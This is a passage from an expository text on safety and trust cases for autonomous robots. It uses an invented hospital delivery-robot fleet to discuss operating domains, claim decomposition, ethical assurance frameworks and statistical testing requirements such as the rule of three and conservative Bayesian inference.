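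A description can also be too coarse. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) note in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that an entry for "doors" is inadequate if some are translucent, because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect those. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they would list children and adults separately.

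The invented hospital's domain might look like this.

| Feature | Included | Excluded | How the robot or staff detect an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Corridors on the mapped delivery routes of four wards | Everywhere else, including stairs, toilets and the car park | The robot compares its position with the map |
| Floor | Dry and level | Wet or sloping | Sensors measure tilt and wheel slip, and cleaners block an area on the map before mopping |
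| Light | Above 20 lux | 20 lux or less | A light sensor |
| Obstacles | Anything the range sensor registers from at least 50 centimetres away | Glass or clear plastic across a route | Staff inspect the routes daily and report new fittings |
| Events | Ordinary ward traffic | Resuscitation calls and fire alarms | The hospital's alarm system signals the robots |

Stating where the robot will work matters as much as stating whose trust is sought and for which tasks. Hawkins and colleagues split the top claim of a safety case in two, so developers must show that the system is safe inside its operating domain and that it stays safe if it leaves. The second part requires the system to detect the domain's boundary, which it can never do perfectly.

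One solution is to measure something related. A car might treat rain as too heavy once its automatic wipers switch to their rapid setting. Hawkins and colleagues consider this acceptable if the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the permitted maximum. Osborne and Hawkins would rather monitor loss of friction than rainfall, since friction is what affects the robot. However, a robot that measures wheel slip detects a wet floor only after driving onto it, so the hospital's cleaners also have to mark the map.

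Sensors are also slow and noisy, so the robot needs a margin. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a drone that can fly in winds below 15 kilometres an hour treats 12 as its limit. A reading that hovers around the limit could make a robot switch repeatedly between normal and restricted operation. The hospital could prevent this by having the robots leave normal operation when the light falls to 25 lux and resume it only after the light has stayed above 30 lux for 30 seconds.

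Some boundaries depend on several variables at once. For the York robots, light of 11 lux or less could become dangerous if the lighting and the infrared camera had both failed. Osborne and Hawkins therefore define a reduced domain, in which a robot with some capability missing may continue under restrictions such as a lower speed. Outside that domain, the robot needs what Hawkins and colleagues call a minimum risk strategy. For example, a hospital robot might move against the wall before stopping during a resuscitation call, to avoid blocking the team.

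Handing control to a person is often too slow. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. A nurse at the far end of a ward can't take over in time to prevent an accident within the robot's next metre of travel.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists early detection of a robot's exit from its validated domain as an open research problem. The hospital therefore has to assign some of this detection to people. If nobody reports a new plastic curtain, for example, the robots may keep operating as usual outside their validated domain.

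### Three claims for the hospital

The hospital can now write its three top claims, which all concern the same 20 robots, running model version 3.2 and stop controller version 1.4. The robots deliver linen, meals and routine medicines within the domain above, on instructions from logged-in ward staff. The hospital excludes urgent blood deliveries until it has settled the ethical question of whether patients must wait for them. The hospital example, including the thresholds, is invented.

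| Who relies on the robots | Claim | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator | The robots cause fewer than one injurious contact per 100,000 robot-hours, and the hospital has taken every reasonably practicable step to reduce the rate further. | The evidence supports the rate with 95% confidence, an independent reviewer finds no practicable step missing, and the safe-success rate is at least 95%. |
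| Nurses who have had a one-hour induction | They are justified in leaving a robot unattended near patients while its light is green, and they keep patients clear when it is amber. | In 1,000 checks outside the domain, the light is wrongly green at most once. In observed encounters, nurses leave a green robot alone at least 90% of the time and keep patients clear of an amber one at least 95% of the time. |
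| Patients on the four wards | They are justified in walking along the corridors without watching out for robots, and they can have the robots held back if they object to them. | In 500 observed encounters, the patient doesn't have to stop or step aside in at least 99%. The same threshold applies separately to 200 encounters with patients using crutches, frames or wheelchairs. Staff clear the corridor of robots within two minutes of every request. |

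If the regulator's claim were only that "the robots are safe", and the robots bruised two patients in their first year, the supplier could call the bruises minor and keep the claim. The precise version needs definitions. An injurious contact is any contact after which a clinician records an injury, including a bruise, and robot-hours exclude time spent parked. The fleet works about 73,000 robot-hours a year, so two bruises would be a rate of 2.7 injurious contacts per 100,000 robot-hours. Two events would be too few to prove that the true rate was above the target, but they would leave the hospital well short of 95% confidence that it was below.

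The claim "Nurses trust the robots" has a different problem. A nurse who left a patient beside an amber robot would count as evidence for it, even though she would be relying on the robot when she shouldn't. The precise criterion sets one threshold for too little reliance and another for too much. Naming the induction also makes it clear that an agency nurse on her first night isn't covered, so the hospital has to train her before her shift or keep the robots off her ward.

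The claim "patients are comfortable with the robots" describes the patients rather than the robots, as a survey of trust does. In *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026), a study of how people perceive robots in healthcare, one participant associated a robot's presence with safety, reasoning that "the hospital is advanced enough" and that robots might check things more than once. Four participants stressed that hospitals shouldn't impose robots uniformly on all patients, and one suggested asking them, "are you comfortable with robots—yes or no?" Patients' right to object at the hospital follows that suggestion only in part, because a patient who objects still has to stay on a ward that uses robots.

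Another reason patients need their own claim is that the people who bear a risk are often not the people who decide it is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues make this observation and want developers to document and communicate the basis for the decision. At the hospital, managers and the regulator accept the risk, but a patient with a walking frame is among those who bear it. An overall average could hide her experience, so the criterion counts patients like her separately.

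One claim can depend on another. If the injury rate is too high, a nurse isn't justified in leaving a robot near a patient, however well she reads the light. But meeting some of the claims doesn't guarantee the others. The robots might injure nobody and the nurses might respond perfectly to the lights, while patients on crutches still had to keep stopping to let robots pass.

### Grading the strength of a claim

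A hospital choosing between suppliers may want to compare claims that cover different robots and wards. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels, T0 to T5, for such comparisons. A level applies to a robot doing particular tasks in a particular domain, so the same robot can be at different levels in different places.

At T0, nobody has substantiated any claim, however impressive the demonstrations. A robot reaches T1 when its narrow, largely predefined behaviour is reproducible under continuous human supervision and independent limits, such as those on speed, force and workspace. At T2, the robot may carry out selected skills autonomously, with monitoring, clear limits on its authority and planned responses to known faults, but a person must still be ready to take over.

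T3 covers a complete task within a validated domain, including recovery from specified problems. The robot must also detect when it should no longer continue, early enough to slow down, recover or get help. At T4, it must handle a defined set of foreseeable failures without immediate human help, across several tasks or combinations of skills. At T5, the claim stays justified as models, tasks and conditions change, because a controlled process determines after each change whether the evidence still applies.

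Assessors consider capability, safety, the physical system, the evidence and how the robot is managed in use. The level can't exceed the weakest safety-critical dimension, and better performance alone doesn't raise it. A robot with a very general model may therefore be limited to T1 or T2, while a narrow industrial machine could reach T4.

The invented hospital's robots complete whole deliveries, so the managers would aim for T3. If the robots couldn't detect in time that they were leaving the domain, the managers could justify T2 at most. T4 would be unrealistic as long as a nurse had to push a robot out of the way when it stopped in a narrow corridor.

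The levels are not a certification scheme. The survey leaves numerical thresholds to standards for each field. Until those standards exist, two assessors could reasonably give the same fleet different levels. None of the five dimensions directly measures whether people rely on the robot appropriately, so a T3 rating would support the regulator's claim much more than the nurses'. A rating can also fall, for instance after an unresolved incident or a change to the robot.

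## Breaking the claim into sub-claims, including ethical ones

No single test could show that patients in the hypothetical hospital are justified in walking along its corridors without watching out for robots. The managers have to break that claim into sub-claims, and break those down further until a test or a record can support each of the lowest ones. It is easy to list plausible sub-claims, but harder to show that together they are enough to support the claim above them and that they can all be true at once.

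### Testing whether the sub-claims are enough

One useful test is to assume every sub-claim is true and look for a way the top claim could still be false. Suppose the managers had only two sub-claims, that the robots hardly ever injure anyone by contact and that they give way to patients. A robot comes quietly round the pharmacy corner and startles a patient with a walking frame, who falls backwards and breaks her hip. Both sub-claims hold, because the robot never touched her and stopped to let her pass, yet she would have been better off watching out for robots. The managers need a third sub-claim, that the robots don't startle people into falling.

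This test finds only the gaps that somebody thinks of, so it helps to write down why the sub-claims are supposed to be enough. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such a reason a warrant. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) gives the example of a knock at the door, which is good evidence that your friend has arrived only if you were expecting her around then. The hospital's unwritten warrant was that a robot can harm a walking patient only by hitting her or getting in her way. If the hospital had written this down, a physiotherapist could have pointed out that it is false.

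*Representing and appraising Toulmin model arguments in trust cases* (Górski, Cyra and colleagues, 2008) makes warrants an explicit part of its notation and collects recurring patterns of argument. In an argument from risk analysis, a system is trustworthy for a user if its developers adequately identified the risks to that user and dealt with every unacceptable one. An argument from decomposition splits a complex property, such as dependability, into simpler ones that engineers can measure. Developers can also argue that they followed an accepted recommendation, or give two independent arguments for the same claim.

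The choice of pattern affects what happens when a sub-claim fails. In an argument from risk analysis, a single unacceptable, unaddressed risk is enough to refute the conclusion. In an argument from decomposition, a failure weakens the conclusion but may not refute it. For example, a device that does not follow a recommendation may still be safe for other reasons, so the reader is left not knowing whether it is safe. If one of two independent arguments fails, the other can still support the conclusion.

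Górski and colleagues built these differences into a tool for assessing cases. Experts rate each fact, assumption and warrant on a four-step scale from "acceptable" to "rejectable", and give one of six levels of confidence. The tool then combines the ratings up to the top claim, using a different rule for each kind of warrant. The four-step rating makes no difference at the lowest level of confidence, because an expert with no evidence has no basis for accepting or rejecting.

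The patients' claim is mostly of the risk-analysis kind. If the robots regularly startled people into falling, an excellent record on contact injuries wouldn't make up for that, so the managers shouldn't average the two results.

### What the DRIVE trust case assumed

Górski's group at the Technical University of Gdańsk had already developed a trust case for a real hospital system, described in *An approach to trust case development*. The system was part of DRIVE, a European project to make the distribution and use of medicines safer and cheaper. Patients wore coded wristbands from admission to discharge, labels identified the drugs, and staff identified themselves with smart cards and PIN codes. A pilot version ran in Milan.

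The top claim was that DRIVE "is trustworthy in its intended context", and the team divided it into six sub-claims:

- DRIVE maintains patients' safety.
- It maintains the privacy of hospital professionals.
- It maintains patients' privacy.
- All actions related to patients' health are accountable.
- The functions that support safety and security are reliable.
- The other five claims are mutually consistent.

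The consistency claim is included because the arguments for the other claims can each be convincing and still contradict one another. One group might show that only a patient's own doctors can open her record, which protects her privacy. Another might show that any doctor can open it in an emergency, which protects her life. The team gave a similar example, in which privacy rules block access to health data in an emergency. But they left conflicting trust targets for future work, so the claim did more to identify the problem than to solve it.

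The top-level argument also depended on the assumption that the analysis of the project's trust objectives was complete and correct. The project had fixed those objectives in advance, and nobody had checked whether any were missing, so the team had only assumed that the sub-claims were enough.

The final trust case contained 97 claims, 92 arguments, 234 facts and 121 assumptions. It had fewer arguments than claims because the team ran out of time. Facts and assumptions are where the reasoning stops, and about a third of these 355 items were assumptions. This proportion is only a rough guide to the strength of the case, because one assumption near the top can matter more than 20 at the bottom.

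The team said it often couldn't find enough facts and had to make assumptions instead. For example, it treated some of the lowest-level claims, that a component had been implemented reliably, as assumptions because it had no access to the evidence. Work on the trust case started late, when the developers were already building the product. The trust case covered the system's design but not its development process, installation or maintenance.

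Other assumptions concerned people, including one that hospital professionals are fully qualified and that their intentions are consistent with pharmaceutical knowledge and the patient's condition. Without this assumption, the team couldn't have argued that DRIVE supported patients' safety, because software generally can't stop a doctor who deliberately prescribes the wrong drug.

The large number of assumptions is partly to the team's credit, because a prose report on DRIVE would have depended on most of them without listing them. But it also means that the conclusion depended on 121 assumptions that somebody still had to check or accept. A hospital that received such a case could sort them into two groups. In the first group are assumptions that a component works, which the hospital could turn into supported claims by asking the supplier for evidence. In the second are assumptions such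 as the honesty and qualifications of the hospital's own doctors, which the hospital would have to ensure itself because no supplier can provide evidence of them.

### Robots that take instructions

A robot that accepts spoken requests needs further sub-claims, because people may ask it to do something dangerous. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* presents RAISE, a method for vehicles that take spoken or written instructions. The researchers, from York University in Canada and the National Institute of Informatics in Japan, wrote two patterns, which are templates with placeholders for a particular vehicle's details.

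The "reject instruction" pattern is an argument that the vehicle refuses dangerous instructions, with separate sub-claims for situations such as being at an intersection. The "accept adequate instructions" pattern is an argument that it carries out safe ones. A safety case needs both, since a vehicle that refused every instruction would still satisfy the "reject instruction" pattern. The researchers stress that the same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. At the hospital, "go round her" might be sensible if the patient is sitting in a chair but dangerous if she is learning to walk again.

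Both patterns come from a type of hazard analysis common in the car industry. The researchers listed the vehicle's functions and the ways each could fail. They combined these failures with nine driving situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and worked out what would happen. They rated each hazardous event by how severe, likely and controllable it was, and set safety goals for the top-priority ones. RAISE then adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when somebody gives a safe instruction in the same situations.

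The researchers don't rate the risk of safe events because they don't consider safe instructions hazardous. This seems to overlook the danger of refusing a safe instruction. If a resuscitation team shouts at a hospital robot to move aside and it refuses, the delay could kill the patient. The hospital should therefore analyse wrongful refusals as separate hazards.

The researchers tried RAISE on SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car using a camera and can follow written instructions. Their top claim was that SimLingo is safe enough to use, and a context node limited this claim to CARLA, a driving simulator. They included the acceptance of safe instructions so that the car would reach its destination without getting too many penalty points. That reason is based on the simulator's scoring system, and a real passenger would have better reasons to want the car to accept safe instructions.

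The exercise showed that developers can use the patterns to lay out an argument and see what evidence it needs. It did not show that SimLingo reliably refuses dangerous instructions, and some of the published results are easy to misread as evidence that it does. *SimLingo* (Renz et al., 2025) reports an average success rate of about 73% at following instructions, measured in a mode where the model is supposed to comply with any instruction, even one to crash into an object. A high score in that mode shows that the model understands instructions, but does not measure whether it would refuse a bad one. The researchers also trained a separate mode where the model has to reject unsafe instructions, and only tests of that mode could support the claim about refusal.

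The 73% figure also comes from checking the paths the model predicted, without letting the car drive along them. To generate the training examples, Renz and colleagues checked for collisions assuming that other road users keep to fixed paths whatever the car does. A context node in the safety case, however, states that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. A reviewer who compared these assumptions would want to know how the model behaves when a pedestrian reacts to the car.

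When the model did control the simulated car, its success rate was about 67% on a benchmark of 220 short routes. Some of the failures may have been harmless, but that rate is weak evidence that the system is sufficiently safe, even in simulation. The RAISE researchers plan to extend the patterns to ambiguous and adversarial instructions. A hospital would need them to cover at least ambiguous instructions, because a visitor who says "take this to my wife, she's in the end bed" may not realise there are four end beds.

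### Fewer deaths overall and wrongs to individuals

The conflicts so far have been between things nearly everyone wants, such as privacy and access in an emergency. Knowing what to do is harder when a system reduces total deaths by exposing particular people to danger.

Suppose the hospital's robots save enough nursing time to prevent two deaths a year, but also cause one fatal fall every five years, always of a patient with a walking frame. On balance, they prevent 1.8 deaths a year, which gives a consequentialist a strong reason to approve them. A deontologist might reply that the hospital is endangering patients with frames, without asking them, for the sake of others. Under Cioroaica and colleagues' 2022 proposal, evaluators would judge the robots in a specified situation, but the consequentialist and the deontologist still disagree here even though the situation is fully specified.

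Šljivo, Lisova and Afshar (2017), in *Agent-centred Approach for Assuring Ethics in Dependable Service Systems*, leave the moral judgement to the user. The top claim of their ethics assurance case is that the provider has done enough to make users aware of every ethically challenging decision the system makes or enables. They find these decisions with existing safety and security analyses, then grade them from 0 to 6. A decision gets a higher grade the less users know about it and the less influence they have over whoever makes it.

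The main example Šljivo and colleagues use is a car that automatically limits its speed while the driver is rushing a sick passenger to hospital. If the driver doesn't know the car can do this, the decision is at level 5. Evidence that the manufacturer has addressed the problem might include a page in the manual, a sticker on the dashboard and a rule that sellers must explain the function. Šljivo and colleagues leave open how much effort is enough.

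Under this approach, the hospital would have to explain the risk of falls clearly. That is better than saying nothing, but the approach is much more suitable for a driver who can choose another car than for a patient who is already on the ward. She could read the explanation, disagree with the hospital's decision and still have to share the corridor with the robots.

Burr and Leslie propose that the project team make the judgement together with the people it affects. In their method, ethical assurance, the team starts with an ethical goal and specifies the system, the setting and what the goal means there. It then identifies the properties that the system and the project need, collects evidence for them, and states the warrants. The project's properties matter because a fair result may depend on who took part in the decisions. For instance, if a team claims that its software is fair because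 it meets a mathematical constraint, the warrant might be that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose that constraint.

Two ethical goals can be related in four ways. Either can be a sub-goal of the other, they can be joint goals that share some supporting claims, or each can have its own case. Burr and Leslie use fairness and explainability as their example and don't recommend any arrangement in general. For the hospital's goals of reducing deaths and protecting individuals, the choice of arrangement could decide the outcome. If protecting individuals were only a sub-goal of reducing deaths, the managers could relax that protection whenever doing so lowered the total number of deaths. If each goal had its own case, both cases might succeed without anyone noticing that the goals conflict, which DRIVE's consistency claim was meant to prevent.

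*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) sets much firmer limits on what a good overall outcome can justify. Under this pattern, developed at the University of York in England, using a system is ethically acceptable if the people affected "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it. The pattern uses four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting human autonomy and justice. Transparency supports all four. For each affected group, developers record the benefits, remaining risks and constraints on human autonomy, then argue that these are distributed fairly.

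Some distributions of benefit and risk are unacceptable however large the total benefit. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit has to receive compensation. The system may not unduly constrain anyone's autonomy. If developers can't remove these problems, Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that deploying the system would be unacceptable. Developers also have to show that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities.

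The hospital's figures look different from this point of view. Suppose a tenth of the patients use walking frames and the benefit of extra nursing time is spread evenly. Among patients with frames, the robots then prevent 0.2 deaths a year and cause 0.2, so this group gains nothing and the other patients get the entire net benefit. The managers would have to make the robots safer for patients with frames or give those patients something in return. They might keep the robots off a corridor whenever somebody is using a frame there.

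After that, a mixed group of specialists and affected people, or their representatives, discusses the distribution that remains. Using a procedure known as reflective equilibrium, they go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts until they can all endorse the distribution without unpalatable compromises. In Porter and colleagues' example of an imagined robo-taxi service, agreement might depend on retraining for the human taxi drivers and on the council publishing air quality data.

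The word "reasonably" makes the test hard to apply. Anyone can object to anything, so the test doesn't give every patient a veto, and somebody has to judge which objections are reasonable. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that powerful parties could dominate the discussion. They recommend adequately representing the most vulnerable groups and including an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to keep the group looking for a conclusion it could justify to everyone. These precautions are sensible, but they don't guarantee agreement. If the group can't agree, the claim of fairness has no support, and the hospital has to change its plans or do without the robots.

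*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), also from the University of York, uses the same ethics pattern, so it would treat the conflict the same way. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The ethics argument goes at the top of the safety case. An argument about the safety of the complete system supports it, and arguments about the individual AI models support the system argument. An ethical decision can then become a set of engineering requirements. If the hospital decided to hold robots back from patients with walking frames, the system would have to keep a certain distance from those patients, the model would have to recognise the frames, and its training data would have to include enough pictures of frames.

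In one of the paper's medical examples, this kind of tracing led engineers to change a model that recommended drug doses for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient with sepsis. The model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The engineers changed the training to penalise large changes, and the model's figure fell to 8%.

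Habli and colleagues admit that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. They suggest one for a robot that helps people with limited mobility get dressed at home. The robot monitors the user, controls the heating, lights and curtains, and can contact a support team. If the team could see through its camera, they might notice sooner that something was wrong, but they would also see the user partly undressed. Specialists from several disciplines write rules for such situations in a formal language, and the language's tools help them look for conflicts between the rules, but people still have to decide which rule should take priority.

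### Whether a diagram hides the value judgement

A possible objection to all of these methods is that a diagram can make a value judgement look like an engineering result. In GSN, "The remaining risk is tolerable" goes in the same kind of rectangle as "The robot stops within 40 centimetres", and a reader may not notice that the hospital has decided to accept a fatal fall every five years. Value judgements are especially easy to miss in definitions. Porter and colleagues' pattern includes a claim that nobody suffers an undue constraint on their autonomy, and they say that what counts as undue is still open to debate. Whoever defines "undue" for a particular system may settle the question before anyone else sees the diagram. Burr and Leslie recognise a related danger, that organisations could use ethical assurance as public relations cover for unethical projects.

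They reply that an open argument is easier to attack. If managers report only that they "carefully considered the ethical issues", a critic has little to challenge. If they publish a diagram, the critic can point to the claim that the risk is tolerable and ask who decided that, and why patients with frames should accept it. People are then more likely to notice an unconvincing or incomplete argument, and critics may be able to use the law to hold the organisation to account.

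This is a good reply as long as the people affected can see and understand the argument, which they can't do if the diagram is confidential. Burr and Leslie accept that intellectual property rights and a lack of technical knowledge often prevent people from checking claims for themselves. They made their notation simpler than GSN so that more people could take part.

Ethical claims should also be worded specifically enough for people to dispute them. A patient would find little to argue with in "The remaining risk is tolerable." The hospital could instead write, "One fatal fall every five years among patients with walking frames is acceptable in return for preventing two deaths a year on the wards." Many people would want to dispute that claim, which is a good reason to state it openly. Value judgements should therefore appear as claims, with the names of the people who made them, and not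 as definitions in a context node.

### The hospital's first two levels

The managers can now break down the patients' claim that they are justified in walking the corridors without watching for robots, and that they can have the robots held back. This is the managers' first draft, and all of it is invented.

| First level | Second level |
|---|---|
| P1. The robots meet the regulator's claim about injurious contacts. | The stop controller halts a robot before it hits anyone hard enough to injure them. The learned model keeps robots well clear of doorways. Robots refuse dangerous instructions and carry out safe ones. The hospital finds the cause of every contact and near miss. |
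| P2. The robots don't startle patients into falling. | Robots chime softly before corners. They wait while anyone with a walking frame goes past. |
| P3. The robots give way to patients. | Patients don't have to stop or step aside in at least 99% of encounters. The same is true of patients using crutches, frames or wheelchairs. |
| P4. Patients can have the robots held back. | Staff explain this to every patient on admission. Staff clear the corridor of robots within two minutes of a request. |
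| P5. The robots protect patients' privacy. | Robots delete camera images as soon as they have used them to steer. Nobody watches the live pictures. |
| P6. No group of patients bears the risks without a fair share of the benefits. | The hospital records harms and benefits separately for patients with walking aids. Patients' representatives have agreed to the distribution. |
| P7. P1 to P6 can all be true at once. | Reviewers have compared every pair of second-level claims under P1 to P6. They have resolved every conflict they found. |

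P2 fills the gap that the patient with the broken hip revealed. The managers should also record the assumption that P1 to P6 cover every important way the robots could harm or wrong a walking patient. They can't prove this, but a nurse or patient who reads the assumption may think of something they missed.

The 14 second-level claims under P1 to P6 make 91 pairs to compare. A small group can do this in a day, although comparing pairs could miss a conflict that only arises when three claims are combined.

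The comparison shows a conflict between safety and privacy. Under P1 the hospital has to find the cause of every contact and near miss, but under P5 the robots delete their images immediately. Suppose a robot brushes against a patient outside the pharmacy at night. The engineers need to know whether the model failed to detect her or classified her as a curtain, but the robot has already deleted the images that might have shown which. Keeping all the images would solve this, but the fleet works 200 robot-hours a day, so the hospital would be storing that many hours of video of patients in their nightclothes every day.

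As a compromise, each robot could hold the last 30 seconds of video in its memory and save it only after a contact or hard braking. With ten such events a day, the hospital would keep five minutes of video instead of 200 hours. Software would blur the faces, two named investigators would have access, and the hospital would delete each clip after 30 days.

The managers can then no longer claim in P5 that robots delete images immediately. They must also limit P1 to finding the causes of contacts and of near misses that involve hard braking, because a robot that passes too close without braking leaves no video. Patients therefore lose some privacy and some safety under the compromise, and those filmed will often be frightened or hurt. The managers should add a claim that these losses are acceptable for the sake of preventing later injuries, and ask the patients' representatives whether they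 agree. If the representatives reject the claim for good reasons, both P7 and the patients' claim are unsupported until the managers find a better arrangement.

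## Gathering evidence before deployment when behaviour varies and the setting is open

One of the invented hospital's robots may pass a parked bed in one run of a test scene and clip it in the next run of the same scene, because its learned model samples randomly. Many of the models covered in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* generate movements by diffusion or flow matching, which refine random noise step by step into a smooth path. Each run can start from different noise.

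### What a passed test shows

The engineers therefore need to estimate the scene's failure rate, *p*, which is the share of runs that would fail if they could repeat the scene forever. One pass shows little more than that *p* is below 100%. Even a robot that hit the bed in 95% of runs would pass one run in 20 on average.

Repeated passes are much stronger evidence. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 5%, the engineers need enough passes in a row that a robot with a 5% failure rate would achieve them at most 5% of the time. That means *0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05*, so *n* must be at least *ln 0.05 / ln 0.95*, or about 58.4, and the robot has to pass 59 times without a failure. If it fails once, the engineers need 93 runs in total to support the same claim.

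Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this sort of confidence means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the system is good enough. If the supplier submitted 20 models that each failed 5% of the time, about one of them would pass all 59 runs. A hospital that keeps testing retrained models until one passes may therefore end up with one that is worse than the limit.

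A 5% failure rate would also be far too high on a ward. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026, *What “Safe Robot” Means*). Showing that a scene's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 passes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

Those passes all have to come from the same scene. If the engineers run 59 different scenes once each, they estimate the average failure rate across scenes of that kind, and could easily miss one doorway where the robot fails half the time.

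### How many injury-free hours the fleet needs

The same reasoning works for injuries per hour. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of none in *T* hours is *e^(−rT)*. This falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. After *T* hours without an injury, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below *3/T*, a result known as the rule of three.

The hospital's target is fewer than one injurious contact per 100,000 robot-hours, so it needs about 300,000 hours without such a contact. At 200 hours a day, the fleet would take 1,500 days, or just over four years. If one injury occurs, the calculation must use the chance of seeing at most one, which is *e^(−rT)(1 + rT)*. This falls to 5% when *rT* is about 4.74, so the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours, or six and a half years.

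The robots must be much safer than required to have a good chance of passing this test. If the true injury rate were half the target, the hospital would expect 1.5 injuries in 300,000 hours, and the chance of having none would be only 22%. Even a fleet with a tenth of the target rate would have a 26% chance of injuring somebody in that time.

Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues cite a calculation by RAND, an American research institute, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

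### How updates and open contexts break the assumptions

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, the software doesn't change and the test conditions represent the conditions of use. All three assumptions are doubtful for the hospital.

Failures tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe "failure regions", sets of inputs that make software fail. A system's surroundings can keep its inputs in such a region for a while. In a hospital, low winter sun on a polished floor might make every robot in a corridor fail for the same half hour. A software update can also cause clustered failures by giving all 20 robots the same new fault on the same night.

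Suppose the engineers run ten tests a night for six nights, and every run on a given night goes the same way because the light is the same. If all 60 runs pass, the engineers effectively have six independent trials, so they can claim only that the failure rate is below 39%, not below 5%. This is an extreme case, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

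Salako and Zhao also found that a flawless record can justify less confidence than a record with some failures. One explanation is that a long run of successes may mean that results come in streaks and a bad streak hasn't started yet. A few isolated failures would be evidence against this.

The software is unlikely to stay unchanged for four years. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, each version would work for about 18,000 hours, which is only enough to support a claim that the rate is below 17 injuries per 100,000 hours. The open setting makes updates more likely, because the supplier may have to retrain the model when the hospital changes its layout or equipment.

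Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this a first approximation, because changing the model also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch. For example, a new model might drive the hospital's robots closer to doorways.

Test conditions can also be unrepresentative from the start. The robots could quickly accumulate hours in empty corridors at night, but those hours would provide little evidence about visiting time. Even after careful daytime testing, new plastic curtains would create situations that the tests didn't include. An update can change what the robots encounter even if the building stays the same, because they will meet different people and obstacles if the new model selects different routes.

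### Combining testing with earlier evidence

The rule of three leaves out everything the hospital knew before the first test. An assessor can include that knowledge in a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But few people can justify a complete prior. If the assessor picks one for mathematical convenience, it may contain assumptions that nobody has evidence for, and these can determine the result when there are few or no failures.

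Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for a goal *g*, a failure rate much lower than the limit *r*, and a probability *θ* that the system already meets it. They then use whichever prior fits that statement and gives the most pessimistic conclusion. With no failures, this prior puts probability *θ* exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit. The hours needed for 95% confidence are then approximately:

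*T = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (r − g)*

For the hospital, *r* is one injury per 100,000 hours. Suppose the goal is 100 times better, at one per 10 million.

| Evidence before testing | Injuries during testing | Robot-hours needed | Days for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rule of three) | 0 | 300,000 | 1,500 |
| None | 1 | 474,000 | 2,370 |
| 90% confidence that the robots meet the goal | 0 | 75,500 | 378 |
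| 50% confidence | 0 | 297,000 | 1,490 |
| 10% confidence | 0 | 519,000 | 2,600 |

Strong earlier evidence cuts the testing time by three quarters, while weak evidence leaves the hospital with more testing than the rule of three requires. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars, where the 275 million miles fell to 69 million with 90% prior confidence and rose to 476 million with 10%. However, "95% confidence" means something different in each approach, so the comparison is only a guide to how much testing each requires.

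The managers would have to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from the record of similar systems that passed similar verification, as the fraction that proved free of safety faults. A simple stop controller might have such a record, but the 90% has to cover the whole robot on the hospital's wards, including the assumption that its sensor detects people in time. The method also can't support any claim stronger than the original goal, however long the testing lasts.

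A single failure can remove the advantage. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 3.88 billion miles, while an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with all failure rates equally likely requires 1.15 billion. Once a death has occurred, the most pessimistic prior is one in which a car that meets its goal is almost perfect. A death would be extremely unlikely with such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car does not meet its goal.

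Zhao and colleagues use a similar method to calculate how far old evidence still applies after an update. Suppose the hospital installs a new model after completing its 75,500 hours. If the managers were certain that the new model was no worse than the old one, they would need no further hours. If they were 99% confident, they would need about 21,000, and at 80% about 193,000. The last figure is higher than the original 75,500 because the managers had strong evidence that the old model met the goal, but have weaker evidence that the new one is no worse.

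Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs that record that a failure happened but not which kind can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The hospital's logs should therefore distinguish needless braking from failure to brake. It can be hard to tell whether braking was needless, because a safe outcome afterwards doesn't show that the robot needed to brake. Investigators have to work out what would have happened if the robot hadn't braked, often with a simulation.

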